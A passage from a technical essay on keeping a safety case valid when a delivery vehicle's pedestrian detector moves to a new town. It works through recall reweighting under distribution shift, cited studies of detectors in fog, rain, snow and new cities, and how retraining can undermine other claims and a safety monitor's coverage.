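The company should therefore treat the result as a strong warning and G4 as lapsed, but it can't yet say that G4 is false. To measure recall in fog to within 0.05, it would need about 270 independent pedestrians if recall is near 0.23, or about 385 if it is near 0.5. It should also spread the observations over many mornings. That would reduce fog's contribution to the uncertainty in the total to about ±0.005, with a small fraction of the effort needed to repeat the 4,600 or so tests from town A.

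### Counting pedestrians, not hours

The weights in the formula are shares of pedestrians, because recall is a proportion of pedestrians. A company is more likely to have shares of time, since weather records and driving logs are in hours. The two kinds of share can differ widely. In the six combinations of road type and time of day that Becker and colleagues used from BDD100K's validation set, night accounts for 43% of the images but only 23% of the people.

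Suppose town B's shares of 70%, 20% and 10% were shares of operating hours, and the vehicle meets 10 pedestrians an hour on clear days, 3 on rainy nights and 2 in fog at dawn. The shares of pedestrians are then about 90%, 8% and 3%, and overall recall is 0.634, so the detector passes. If the dawn market raises the rate in fog to 30 an hour, fog's share of pedestrians rises to 28% and overall recall falls to 0.527, even though the weather and the detector are the same.

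The threefold increase in pedestrians in Town B undermined G2 but need not affect G4. If the number of pedestrians triples in every situation, the share of pedestrians in each situation stays the same, and so does recall.

G4.MIX therefore needs its own evidence, and the company can't be sure of the shares until it has spent time in the town. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the operating domain's mix as uncertain and carries that uncertainty into its comparison of test scenarios with real-world data. It criticises earlier methods for assuming that the data describe the domain reliably. Popov also treats the share of miles in each driving condition as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through. In town B, a small error in the shares could change the verdict. With rainy nights at 20% and fog recall at 0.227, the total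 drops below 0.63 once fog accounts for more than about 1.5% of pedestrians.

### The same situation in another town

The company measured the clear-day recall of 0.650 in town A and used it for town B, so the calculation assumes that recall within a situation is the same in both towns. The result depends more on this assumption than on the fog figure. Clear days account for 70% of town B's pedestrians, so if recall on clear days were 0.05 lower there, the total would fall by 0.035, almost as much as it changes across the whole confidence interval for fog.

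Herd and colleagues make a related assumption, that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, and they mention that dark clothing at night could break it. Wiesbrock makes the assumption a rule for engineers, who should keep dividing the domain until the system is likely to fail equally often on any sample from the same class. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. Each new condition also multiplies the number of situations. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 situations, and most of them would have no test images.

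Some evidence suggests that weather and time of day are not enough to describe the conditions a test result covers. Becker and colleagues compared their vehicle detector across the conditions in BDD100K by measuring the distance between its performance curves. Among daytime images, overcast, rainy and snowy ones differed from clear ones by 0.41 to 0.50, about the level of random variation. Daytime images of city streets and highways differed by 1.14, about four times the random variation in that comparison. Some of that difference may come from the size and number of vehicles in view. Even so, dividing the daytime tests only by weather would have separated images on which this detector performed similarly and missed the larger difference between road types.

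The company could treat the assumption as likely instead of certain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old evidence adds in that case. In their example, a vehicle has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They are 90% confident that summer is no worse, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, their confidence that the vehicle fails in at most 1 scenario in 1,000 is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, roughly as much as another 120 summer scenarios would. Further winter data would add less and less, because their confidence that summer is no worse limits the benefit.

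The company can't use this argument for town B as a whole, because the fog gives it good reason to expect worse performance there. It might be able to use the argument for clear days alone, but only if it had reason to believe that clear days in town B are no harder for the detector than clear days in town A. Town A's test results can't show this, however many pedestrians they include. A short test in town B would help, but it would reveal only a large difference. With 300 pedestrians, the interval is about 0.05 each way, so the company could easily miss a fall in clear-day recall from 0.65 to 0.61, which would lower the total by 0.028.

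## Which kinds of shift old test results can survive

Before the company reuses town A's clear-day recall, it needs a reason to think that clear days in town B differ only in ways that don't affect the detector or that the company can correct for. The
possible corrections depend on which part of the relation between images and correct answers has changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let *x* be an image, or the part of an image inside one box, and let *y* be the correct answer for it, such as "pedestrian" or "not a pedestrian". Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be how often each combination occurs in town A's test data, and *q*(*x*, *y*) how often it occurs in town B. There are two ways to factor such a distribution:

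*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x*|*y*)

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer for a given image, and *p*(*x*|*y*) is the probability of an image given its right answer. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define three kinds of shift, in each of which one factor changes and its partner stays the same:

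- Covariate shift: *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), but *q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*). Rainy nights are more common in town B, but a picture of a person in the rain is still a picture of a person.
- Label shift: *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), but *q*(*x*|*y*) = *p*(*x*|*y*). Town B has more pedestrians, and they look like town A's.
- Concept shift: *q*(*y*|*x*) ≠ *p*(*y*|*x*), but *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*). The streets look the same, but town B's regulator counts people on electric scooters as pedestrians and town A's did not.

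Under covariate shift, each test result from town A is still correct, and only the average is out of date. The detector would find and miss the same people if it were given identical images in town B.

Label shift does even less harm to recall, which doesn't depend on how many pedestrians there are, but it can lower other scores, such as the share of detections that are right. Suppose the detector accepts 65% of the boxes that contain a pedestrian and 1% of the boxes that don't. If 10% of boxes contain a pedestrian, 88% of its detections are right. In a quieter town where only 2% do, the figure is 57%, although the detector and its recall are the same. So G4, the claim about recall, could keep its support while a claim about unnecessary stops lost it. Recall does change if the mix of pedestrians changes, for example because more of them are children. The company can correct for that with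 the same weighted sum as for situations, provided somebody labelled the children separately.

Under concept shift, how much of the old test survives depends on why the correct label changed. With the scooter riders, only the labels are wrong, so the company can relabel the old images and recalculate recall without collecting new ones. But suppose a dark shape in a doorway is nearly always a rubbish bag in town A and quite often a sleeping person in town B. Town A's labels were right for town A, so relabelling those images would not help, and the company needs labelled images from town B.

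Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with an entirely new class of object. That case is clearer if treated separately, because there are no old examples of the new class. They also distinguish inputs outside the operating domain, such as a Chinese road sign in front of a car built for Europe, from inputs inside the domain that the data barely cover, such as a rare European sign. Fog at dawn is outside the domain until the company edits C1, the definition of the domain. After that it is inside, but town A's test set has no examples of it at all, so the old results contain no information about recall in those conditions.

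### Importance weighting

The standard correction for the first two kinds of shift is importance weighting. Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the detector gets a case right and 0 if it doesn't. The score in town B is the average of *c* under *q*, and multiplying and dividing by *p* turns it into an average over town A's data:

Σ *c*(*x*, *y*) *q*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *c*(*x*, *y*) *w*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*x*, *y*), where *w*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*, *y*)

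So the company multiplies each old result by its weight *w* and takes the average. Factoring *p* and *q* as above gives

*w* = [*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)] × [*q*(*y*|*x*) / *p*(*y*|*x*)]

Under covariate shift the second ratio is 1, so *w* = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which the company can estimate from unlabelled images of town B. Under label shift, the other factorisation gives *w* = *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*). If the company describes each pedestrian only by situation, such as "rainy night", the weight is the ratio of that situation's shares in the two towns, and the result is the weighted sum from the previous section.

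Even when weighting works, it makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 pedestrians in town A includes 50 on rainy nights, and the company wants to estimate recall for a fog-free town where rainy nights account for 30% of pedestrians. Each rainy-night result gets a weight of 6 and each clear-day result a weight of 0.74. The weighted sample is then about as informative as 430 equally weighted results, using the common approximation (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². If the sample had included only 5 pedestrians on rainy nights, that number would be about 54.

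The method breaks down when a condition is missing from the old tests. Fog at dawn has a share of 10% in town B and 0% in town A's tests, so its weight would be 10 divided by 0, and there is no old result to apply it to. Software that rescales the remaining weights to add up to the right total won't warn about this. With town B's shares of 70% clear days and 20% rainy nights, and the recalls of 0.650 and 0.581 used earlier, the rescaled answer is 0.635, which passes the illustrative threshold of 0.63. With the recall from the small fog trial included, the total was 0.594, which clearly fails.

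The old results still limit the total recall for town B. If recall in the other two situations is unchanged, the total must lie between 0.571 and 0.671, because recall in fog must lie between 0 and 1. This range includes the threshold, so the old results don't settle G4, but they would if fog were rare enough or the margin wide enough.

Nobody can look up *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) for images, because exactly the same image never occurs twice. A common workaround is to train a classifier to predict which town an image came from. If it is trained on equal numbers of images from each town and gives an image a probability *s* of coming from town B, that image's weight is *s*/(1 − *s*). But if shop signs or paving always reveal the town, the classifier puts *s* near 0 for every old test image, and almost no usable evidence remains, even if those features don't affect the detector. The company therefore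 has to compare the towns on a shorter description, such as weather, light and the size of each pedestrian in the image. The answer is correct only if that description includes everything that affects recall, which is P1, the premise that every dependency that matters is in the record.

When the relation between image and answer has changed, the second ratio in *w* is no longer 1, and estimating it requires correct answers for images from the new town. In pure concept shift, *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*), so weights based on images alone all equal 1 and the method returns the old score.

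### How well reweighting worked in a text classifier

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured both situations, though with text instead of images. Their software sorts written requests by what the user wants and answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, and coverage is the share of requests it answers. They chose the threshold on old data, aiming for precision of at least 0.90, then changed the requests in controlled ways, with 30 repetitions for each of five trained models.

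In the label-shift experiment, Priye and colleagues raised the share of requests that fit none of the software's categories from about 6% in the original evaluation data to 30%. With the old threshold, precision fell to 0.753. They then reweighted the old data using the true shares and chose a new threshold. This brought precision back up to 0.935 but lowered coverage to 0.455, so the software declined more than half of all requests. When they used weights estimated by a classifier instead of the true shares, precision was 0.867, below the target, at a coverage of 0.687.

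After the shift, the old evidence could still support a claim of 90% precision, but the claim now applied to a system that did much less. For the delivery vehicle, declining to answer would mean stopping.

Priye and colleagues changed the relation between input and answer by turning a fraction of the software's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the text of the requests alone. Reweighting could not help because the distribution of requests had not changed. With a fraction of 5%, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 at a coverage of 0.517. With 10%, no threshold passed in any repetition, even with fresh labels. A monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

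The experimenters created these shifts themselves, each of a single kind, so they knew which correction to apply. A company that moves a vehicle to a new environment doesn't know which kinds of shift it faces, and probably faces several at once. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured a sharp loss in performance when a detector moved from day to night, but acknowledges that it concentrated on covariate shift and did little on the other two kinds.

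### Detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests five camera detectors trained on clear daytime images from BDD100K, the American collection that Herd and colleagues used. The test images, from another collection called ACDC, were taken in bad weather and at night. The paper measures average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The table gives the drop in average precision relative to clear BDD100K images, as a range over the five detectors.

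| Objects | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four types | 0–3% | 19–35% | 16–24% | 50–63% |
| People | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% |
| Cars | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% |
| Buses | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% |

The losses seem at first to make tracing easier, because they line up with conditions that anyone would list in an operating domain. Darkness is clearly the worst of these. One of the five detectors, Faster R-CNN, found 59% of people on clear days and 39% at night.

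In fog, however, every detector lost about a tenth of its score on people. The average in the top row hides this loss because all five did better on buses in fog than in clear weather, though the fog images contain only 23 buses.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to the environment alone, but their design does not support this. They had no clear-weather test on ACDC, so each comparison changes the dataset, including its places, cameras and labelling, as well as the weather. Weather alone does not easily explain why rain halves the score on buses when fog leaves it unchanged. The buses in the rain images may have been of an unfamiliar kind.

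*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) gives a clearer example of a condition being blamed or credited for the effect of something else. Yang and Bos tested five detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, on scans from snowstorms in Michigan. The detectors had been trained only on clear weather, yet all five scored higher on scans with heavier falling snow. Filtering out the snowflakes raised scores by 6.72% on average, but the trend remained, so the falling snow did lower scores, while something that accompanied it raised them by more.

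The detectors' success depended mainly on how many laser points landed on a car and how far away it was. In a model that predicted which cars the detectors would find, these two factors accounted for 40 to 50% of the importance, and snowfall for less than 3%. Cars in heavy snow returned more points, possibly because the snow lying on them added surface and scattered the light more evenly. Canadian data from a different sensor showed the same upward trend, though less steadily.

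An engineer tracing a move to a snowy town would be right to mark the "snow" branch for testing. But if the system scored well on that test in Michigan and the company filed the result under "heavy snow", it would be wrong to reuse that score for a town with heavy snow where parked cars are further away than in the Michigan test.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), Patel and Jung combined four networks into one LiDAR detector and rejected any detection in which the networks' average confidence was too low. They chose the cut-off in clear weather so that, on average, at most 10% of the accepted detections in a frame were wrong. That share rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. Average confidence separated right from wrong detections as well as before, but there were more wrong ones, which resembles label shift. The rainy scenes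 also came from different places with different traffic, so Patel and Jung don't claim that rain was the cause.

They also show how little such data can prove. Across all the changes in distance, weather and data set they tried, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a definite verdict when they counted each frame as independent. But frames from one drive share the same road, weather and cars, and only 5 verdicts remained when they counted each recorded sequence once. Their data included just 24 rainy daytime sequences.

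### New cities, countries and camera positions

The most direct recent test of a move between cities is a track of the 2026 AI City Challenge, a competition for traffic-camera software. Teams trained detectors on images from one city, and a server scored them on a hidden mixture of images from that city and another. Kim (2026), in *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection*, reports an average precision of 0.767 on validation images from the training city and 0.327 on the mixture. Further training on larger images raised these scores to 0.789 and 0.347. But the original detector scored 0.365 on the mixture when it was given larger images without further training. A higher validation score was therefore a poor guide to which version would do better on the mixture, although Kim cautions that the retrained version ran with a stricter confidence setting, which probably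 lowered its score somewhat.

The winning team, Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026), did much better, reaching 0.475 after first training on 40,000 images from other traffic collections. Their paper, *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection*, lists road layout, camera viewpoint, colour and the mix of vehicles as likely reasons why detectors fail in a new city. Nobody could check which of these mattered, or how much of the gap is due to the second city, because the server returned one score for both cities together.

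Studies of moves between countries have found at least one specific cause of lost performance. According to *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026), earlier work by Wang and colleagues traced much of the loss between LiDAR data sets to differences in object size. The sensor measures only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the rest, and *CornerPoint3D* (2025) explains that the estimate goes wrong when the average size differs from that in the training data. Few engineers would have listed the average length of a parked car in an operating domain before this cause was found.

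Different labelling rules could also explain part of such losses, which would make that part a form of concept shift. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, moved detectors between four image collections and then gave credit for answers that used a near-synonym of the right label. This recovered only 0.012 to 0.036 of average precision, whereas most of the moves had lowered it by more than 0.1. So naming explained only a small part of the loss, at least among these collections. The test did not cover other differences in labelling, such as how tightly people draw the boxes.

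Most companies would list road type as a condition, and changing it can reduce performance more in one direction than the other. *HiLO* (2025) describes a learned system that merges the object lists from several sensors. The system's score fell by 7.3 percentage points when it moved from motorways to city streets, and by 21.4 when it moved from city streets to motorways.

Moving a vehicle's cameras can make a detector less accurate even when the environment stays the same. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) simulated the same drives, with identical weather, streets and pedestrians, as seen by six cameras on a large SUV and by six on a small car, where they sat 50 cm lower and closer together. They trained six detectors on one set of views and tested them on the other, and average precision fell by a mean of 19.6 points.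 StreamPETR lost 37.3 points, while the two versions of BEVFormer lost 7.2. Only the camera position differed, so the researchers could be certain that it caused the drop. By generating artificial training images from the new position, they cut the loss on the small car from 18.5 points to 7.8.

### When a trace by named conditions gives the right answer

Tracing works for the changes that G4 was split to handle. If a town differs from town A only in having more rainy nights, the trace correctly marks G4.MIX and leaves G4.DAY and G4.RAIN unmarked. If the town has fog, the absence of a claim G4.FOG shows what data to collect.

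Patel and Jung state when such reasoning is valid. If a system stays within a limit in every condition, it stays within that limit under any mix of those conditions, provided that the data within each condition have the same distribution in operation as in the test. P3 holds for G4.DAY only if this proviso is true.

Suppose town B's streets are narrow, so the company also mounts the camera on a smaller vehicle, half a metre lower. The weather and light entries stay the same, and the installed file is still the tested file, so the integrity checks under G5 pass. If the record doesn't mention the camera's height, the trace leaves G4.DAY unmarked, although its evidence was collected with the camera in the higher position. The trace could similarly overlook the effect of the stallholders' white coats within G4.FOG. Adding camera height or clothing to the record afterwards repairs P1 for that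 one dependency, but doesn't show the company what else is missing.

In practice, an unmarked recall claim is best treated as unconfirmed until a sample from the new town supports it. Patel and Jung's test allows for this because it has three possible outcomes for an old performance target in a new condition: applicable, not applicable and not determined. A lapsed claim should be classed as "not determined". Clearing a claim can take a lot of data. To confirm that at most 1% of detections are wrong, the test needs at least 368 independent frames or sequences without an error.

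How much data the company would need for G4.DAY depends on how far true recall exceeds the required minimum. If clear-day recall must be at least 0.63 and is really 0.65, the company would need roughly 1,500 independent pedestrians in town B, over a third of the original clear-day test, for an even chance of confirming with 95% confidence that recall meets the minimum. If recall were really 0.75, about 35 would be enough.

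## Why repairing one claim can damage others

The delivery company has good reason to think that its detector is too poor in fog for town B, so confirming G4.DAY would not be enough to put the vehicle on the road. The company has three possible repairs. It can narrow the operating domain to leave out fog, gather more evidence about the model it already has, or retrain the model on foggy images. (Whichever it chooses, G2 also needs a new hazard analysis because of the cobbles and the extra pedestrians.)

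P4, the premise that an engineer can repair a damaged claim without disturbing the others, was plausible for the reactor trip system. Whether it holds for the delivery vehicle depends heavily on which repair the company chooses.

### Keeping the vehicle out of the fog

If the company removes fog at dawn from C1, it no longer needs G4.FOG. The model stays the same, and so do its results on clear days and rainy nights.

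The mix of conditions changes, however. Without the 10% of pedestrians in fog, rainy nights account for about 22% of the pedestrians in town B, and overall recall is 0.635, just above the illustrative threshold of 0.63. Reweighting gave the same figure when it ignored the fog, which was misleading then, but the figure is correct if the vehicle stays out of fog. The dawn parcels still have to be delivered, though. If the company moved those rounds to rainy nights and the vehicle met as many pedestrians there, the share of pedestrians met on rainy nights would rise to 30% and the detector would fail to meet the threshold. G4.MIX therefore needs a new count once the timetable has changed.

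The company also needs evidence that the vehicle will stay out of fog. Parking it until mid-morning avoids most of it, but fog can linger or form after the vehicle has set off. Nobody has tested the monitor that G6 relies on in fog, and a monitor like SMIRK's gets no image to check when the detector finds nothing. A separate moisture sensor might work better. If the vehicle stops on a foggy road, a driver may run into it from behind, a hazard that the analysis for town A didn't need to cover. This repair doesn't affect the recall claims for the other situations, but it adds a claim about avoiding fog and reopens G2, G4.MIX and G6.

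### More evidence about the same model

Testing the existing model in fog affects the other claims least. The installed file stays the same, so G5 is still supported, and the test cannot change how the detector performs on clear days.

The repair works only if recall in fog is at least 0.586, and the first trial measured 0.227. That trial was tiny, so a better test could give a very different figure. But the company will most likely replace a lapsed claim with a false one, and then have to choose one of the other two repairs.

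It will then have several hundred labelled examples of pedestrians in fog, the data it needs for retraining. If it trains on them, they can no longer independently test the new model, so G4.FOG needs a second collection. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) points out that some earlier work on repairing models used part of the test set for the repair, which tends to make the repair look better than it is.

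### Claims that share data

As the foggy images show, one collection of data often supports several claims. The coverage report behind G3 counts images, the recall results behind G4 come from some of the same images, and the developers may have used others to set up the monitor behind G6. Moving images from the test set to the training set could improve the coverage of the training data while removing the evidence for recall.

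The repair could also change the monitor. Suppose the monitor, like SMIRK's, flags inputs that match the training data poorly. Once the company adds foggy images to that data and rebuilds the monitor, fog no longer counts as a poor match. If the retrained detector is still poor in fog, the vehicle may now drive through conditions in which it used to stop.

GSN can't show these links, so they have to be in the separate record that Kelly and McDermid proposed. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) measured how complete such records are in 714 public machine-learning projects that use DVC, a tool that stores the result of each step, such as preparing data or evaluating a model. DVC automatically applies selective invalidation to evidence by repeating a step only if one of its listed inputs has changed.

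Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes from the projects' histories. DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of the work of rerunning everything. But in 3.3% of the changes, it reused at least one result whose underlying code or settings had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. They examined 40 of these cases by hand and found a real unlisted dependency in 36, and in 14 the change could plausibly have altered the result. Reused evaluation results were out of date most often, at about 4.9%, compared with 2.0% for data preparation.

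One of the projects is the software the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes for tax. In January 2024, somebody corrected one line in the script that calculates how fair the valuations are across different properties. The script wasn't on the list of inputs, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The maintainers later added the scripts to the list, and Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found no more out-of-date results in the 141 changes that followed.

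A company with a regulator would probably keep better records than most of these projects, only 22 of which had five or more stars on GitHub. Much of the gap is also easy to close. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla used software to list the code that each step imports, the share of changes with an out-of-date result fell to 0.4%, while the share of steps rerun rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. But listing imports can't reveal that a hazard analysis relies on a stopping distance for asphalt.

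A complete record would make tracing safer but would not always save work. If the record lists the model as an input to every recall test, as it should, then retraining the model marks all of those tests. P1 holds and the trace is correct, but the company can't reuse any of the test results without checking them.

### Why retraining differs from replacing a part

A supplier can replace one of a brake's two pumps without changing the other. A detector has no separate part for fog. It calculates its output from millions of numbers called weights and uses the same weights for foggy and clear images, so changing them to improve detection in fog can also change detection in clear conditions.

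Let *θ* be the list of weights, and let *L*_fog(*θ*) and *L*_day(*θ*) measure the model's error on foggy and clear images. One step of training on foggy images changes the weights to

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*_fog(*θ*)

where *η* is a small positive number and the gradient ∇*L*_fog gives the direction in which the error in fog rises fastest. To a first approximation, the error on clear days becomes

*L*_day(*θ*′) ≈ *L*_day(*θ*) − *η* ∇*L*_day(*θ*) · ∇*L*_fog(*θ*)

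The step that improves the detector in fog also improves it on clear days if the last product is positive, but makes it worse on clear days if the product is negative. If the detector used entirely separate weights for fog and clear days, the product would always be zero, and retraining for fog would not affect performance on clear days.

The damage can be large. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a detector trained on simulated daytime images and then on night images. Its average precision at night was 35.3, slightly better than the 33.8 of a detector trained only on night images, but its daytime precision fell from 36.2 to 28.8. A related network, which labels every pixel of an image, scored 29 at night after training on one condition after another, compared with 78 for a network trained only on night images.

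When trained on all the conditions together, the detector avoided the loss, scoring 36.4 by day and 34.2 at night, slightly above both single-condition detectors. So the company should keep town A's images in the training set when it adds the foggy ones. This makes damage to G4.DAY less likely, but the company still needs a test to rule it out.

Changing fewer weights doesn't solve the problem either. A study by You and colleagues compared 16 methods for correcting a trained image classifier's mistakes. Some retrain the whole model, while others look for the few neurons responsible for the mistakes and adjust only those. On average, adjusting selected neurons lowered accuracy by about 1%, whereas retraining the whole model raised it by 0.17%. The researchers suggest that altering individual neurons disrupts how they work together. None of the 16 methods achieved the best repairs while also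 improving accuracy and avoiding harm to fairness, robustness or the cases that the old model got right.

### The same score with different mistakes

Even if recall on clear days stays at 0.650, the new detector may miss different people. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, changing only the random seed. Both versions were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, the second version got about 5.2% of the images wrong that the first got right. Such errors are called negative flips. When Yan and colleagues compared a much stronger classifier with an old one, about 3% of the images were still negative flips.

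If the company's retrained detector had the same rate on the 4,242 clear-day pedestrians, it would miss about 220 people whom the old one found, and find about 220 whom the old one missed. Recall would stay the same, but the risk would change if many of the newly missed people were children or were close to the vehicle. Training methods can reduce the number of flips. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, penalising the new model for departing from the old one, particularly where the old one was right, cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that flips are most likely when developers add new categories, as the company might if its detector had to recognise scooter riders.

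The retest on clear days costs little because the company already has the images and labels. Suppose retraining raises recall in fog to 0.70. If nothing else changes, overall recall in town B is 0.641, which passes. If clear-day recall also falls by 0.02, overall recall is 0.627, which fails. The company can check for this fall by running both models on the same 4,242 pedestrians and counting how many each model detects that the other misses. If the cases are independent and the models disagree on 10% of them, the 95% interval for the difference in recall is about ±0.01, half as wide as it would be with a fresh sample for each model.

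But if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on these images, the images gradually become part of the training process and the score becomes too optimistic. The images also come from town A, so passing this test doesn't resolve the earlier doubt about clear days in town B.

### How a better controller made a vehicle less safe

Retraining can affect more than the detector. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated car in which one learned module interprets the sensors and another drives. They trained a new version of the sensor module from a different random start, with the same design, sensors and data. The new version mapped the car's surroundings almost as well as the old one (0.586 against 0.593). But when they connected it to the unchanged driving module, the car's driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100.

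The driving module received the first module's internal values rather than a list of objects, and the two versions of the first module represented the same street with different values. A small adapter between the modules restored the score to 98.51. If the monitor behind G6 reads the detector's internal values, retraining the detector could break the monitor in the same way, and an adapter would need its own testing. A monitor that uses only the image would be safer in this respect.

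Even a monitor with its own sensor and no learned parts can become less effective. Developers would like to assess such a monitor once and then update the controller, the component that drives, as often as they like. The rate of accidents would be

accidents per km = hazards per km × (1 − coverage)

where a hazard is a situation in which the controller would crash without help, and coverage is the share of hazards in which the monitor prevents the crash. If coverage stayed the same, each update would require only a new figure for the controller.

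Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested how training a controller affects a safety monitor's ability to prevent its crashes in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They saved a neural network that drives a simulated car at five points in its training, labelled C1 to C5. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was ordinary software that used LiDAR to detect obstacles and brake. Each controller drove 150 trips at four traffic levels, with four random variations of each combination, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. When a controller crashed, the researchers replayed the run and let the monitor brake only during the last two seconds, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them.

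| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Normal | C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice the vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

C5 was the safest controller by itself. But with the monitor, the car crashed more often under C5 than under C2 at all four levels of traffic. In the worst case, with twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less than C2 without the monitor but 18% more with it. An engineer who reused the coverage measured with C2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for C5, averaged over the traffic levels, but the measured rate was 0.174.

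The monitor's coverage changes for the same reason that recall changes between towns. Coverage is a weighted average over different kinds of hazard, and the controller determines the weights. Retraining the controller therefore puts the monitor in a new environment, even if the vehicle stays on the same street.

Invented figures for the delivery vehicle show how this could happen. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the detector's failures in thick fog but only 10% of those involving white coats. In a month, the old detector fails 80 times in fog and 20 times with white coats. The monitor catches 74 of these failures and 26 get through. Retraining cuts the failures in fog to 10 but raises those with white coats to 30. The detector now fails 40 times a month instead of 100, but the monitor catches only 12 of these failures, so the number that get through rises from 26 to 28.

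If retraining had reduced both kinds of failure, fewer would have got past the monitor, though coverage might still have fallen. Assuming the monitor still catches the same share of each kind, the vehicle becomes less safe only if the new detector produces more failures of a kind that the monitor often misses. Comparing the two detectors' failures by kind would reveal this, but comparing their overall recall would not.

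Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that such results are common. Without the monitor, their car crashed every two to three kilometres even with the best controller, and they followed only one course of training. But the experiment shows that developers can't assume in a safety argument that coverage will stay the same. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the learned component and its monitor together after every change. For the delivery vehicle, that means redoing the tests behind G6 whenever the detector changes, even though G6 doesn't mention the detector and the diagram has no arrow between G6 and G4.

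### Transfer assurance

If every retraining reopened the whole argument, companies would have a reason to avoid updates, including ones that make their vehicles safer. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to limit the work, which builds on the AMLAS method. It has three stages:

1. Initial development. The developers build the model and its safety case with AMLAS, then use the assumptions, contexts and evidence in the case to decide what to monitor in operation.
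2. Change analysis. When a monitor or a developer signals a change, experts assess its effects on the safety case and choose how to update the model, the case or both. Picardi and colleagues don't expect software to make this assessment.
3. Redevelopment. The developers retrain the model if necessary, repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS, and update the monitors.

The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze many of a network's layers and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues suggest that parts of the argument could stay fixed in the same way. If a company adds a small set of images, it has to justify the new images and labels, but it may not need to justify the old data or the frozen part of the model again.

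This argument is convincing for some claims. The old images are as varied as before, and a monitor that reads only frozen layers receives the same values for the same image. The argument is much less convincing for recall, because a clear-day image also passes through the retrained layers, so the detector's answer can still change. Freezing 90% of the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the same share of the evidence for G4.DAY still applies.

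Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no strategy yet for partly assuring models that learn incrementally. They also had no guidance on when to collect data, relabel it or restrict the system's use. Their proposal is a plausible outline that they had not yet tried on a real update.

A company could get closer to replacing a part by keeping the old model unchanged and adding a second one for fog. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* tests this design with day and night. Software chose the right model almost every time, and average precision by day was 36.15, compared with 36.23 for the daytime model alone. For the delivery vehicle, G4.DAY could then remain supported as long as the software sends clear-day images to the old model. The company would need a new claim that the software chooses the right model, and light mist may be harder to classify than nightfall. It would also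 have to measure the delay again for G5, since choosing between two models took about 3 milliseconds in a related experiment. The researchers warn that a separate model for every combination of conditions would soon become impractical.

### Later work on updated models

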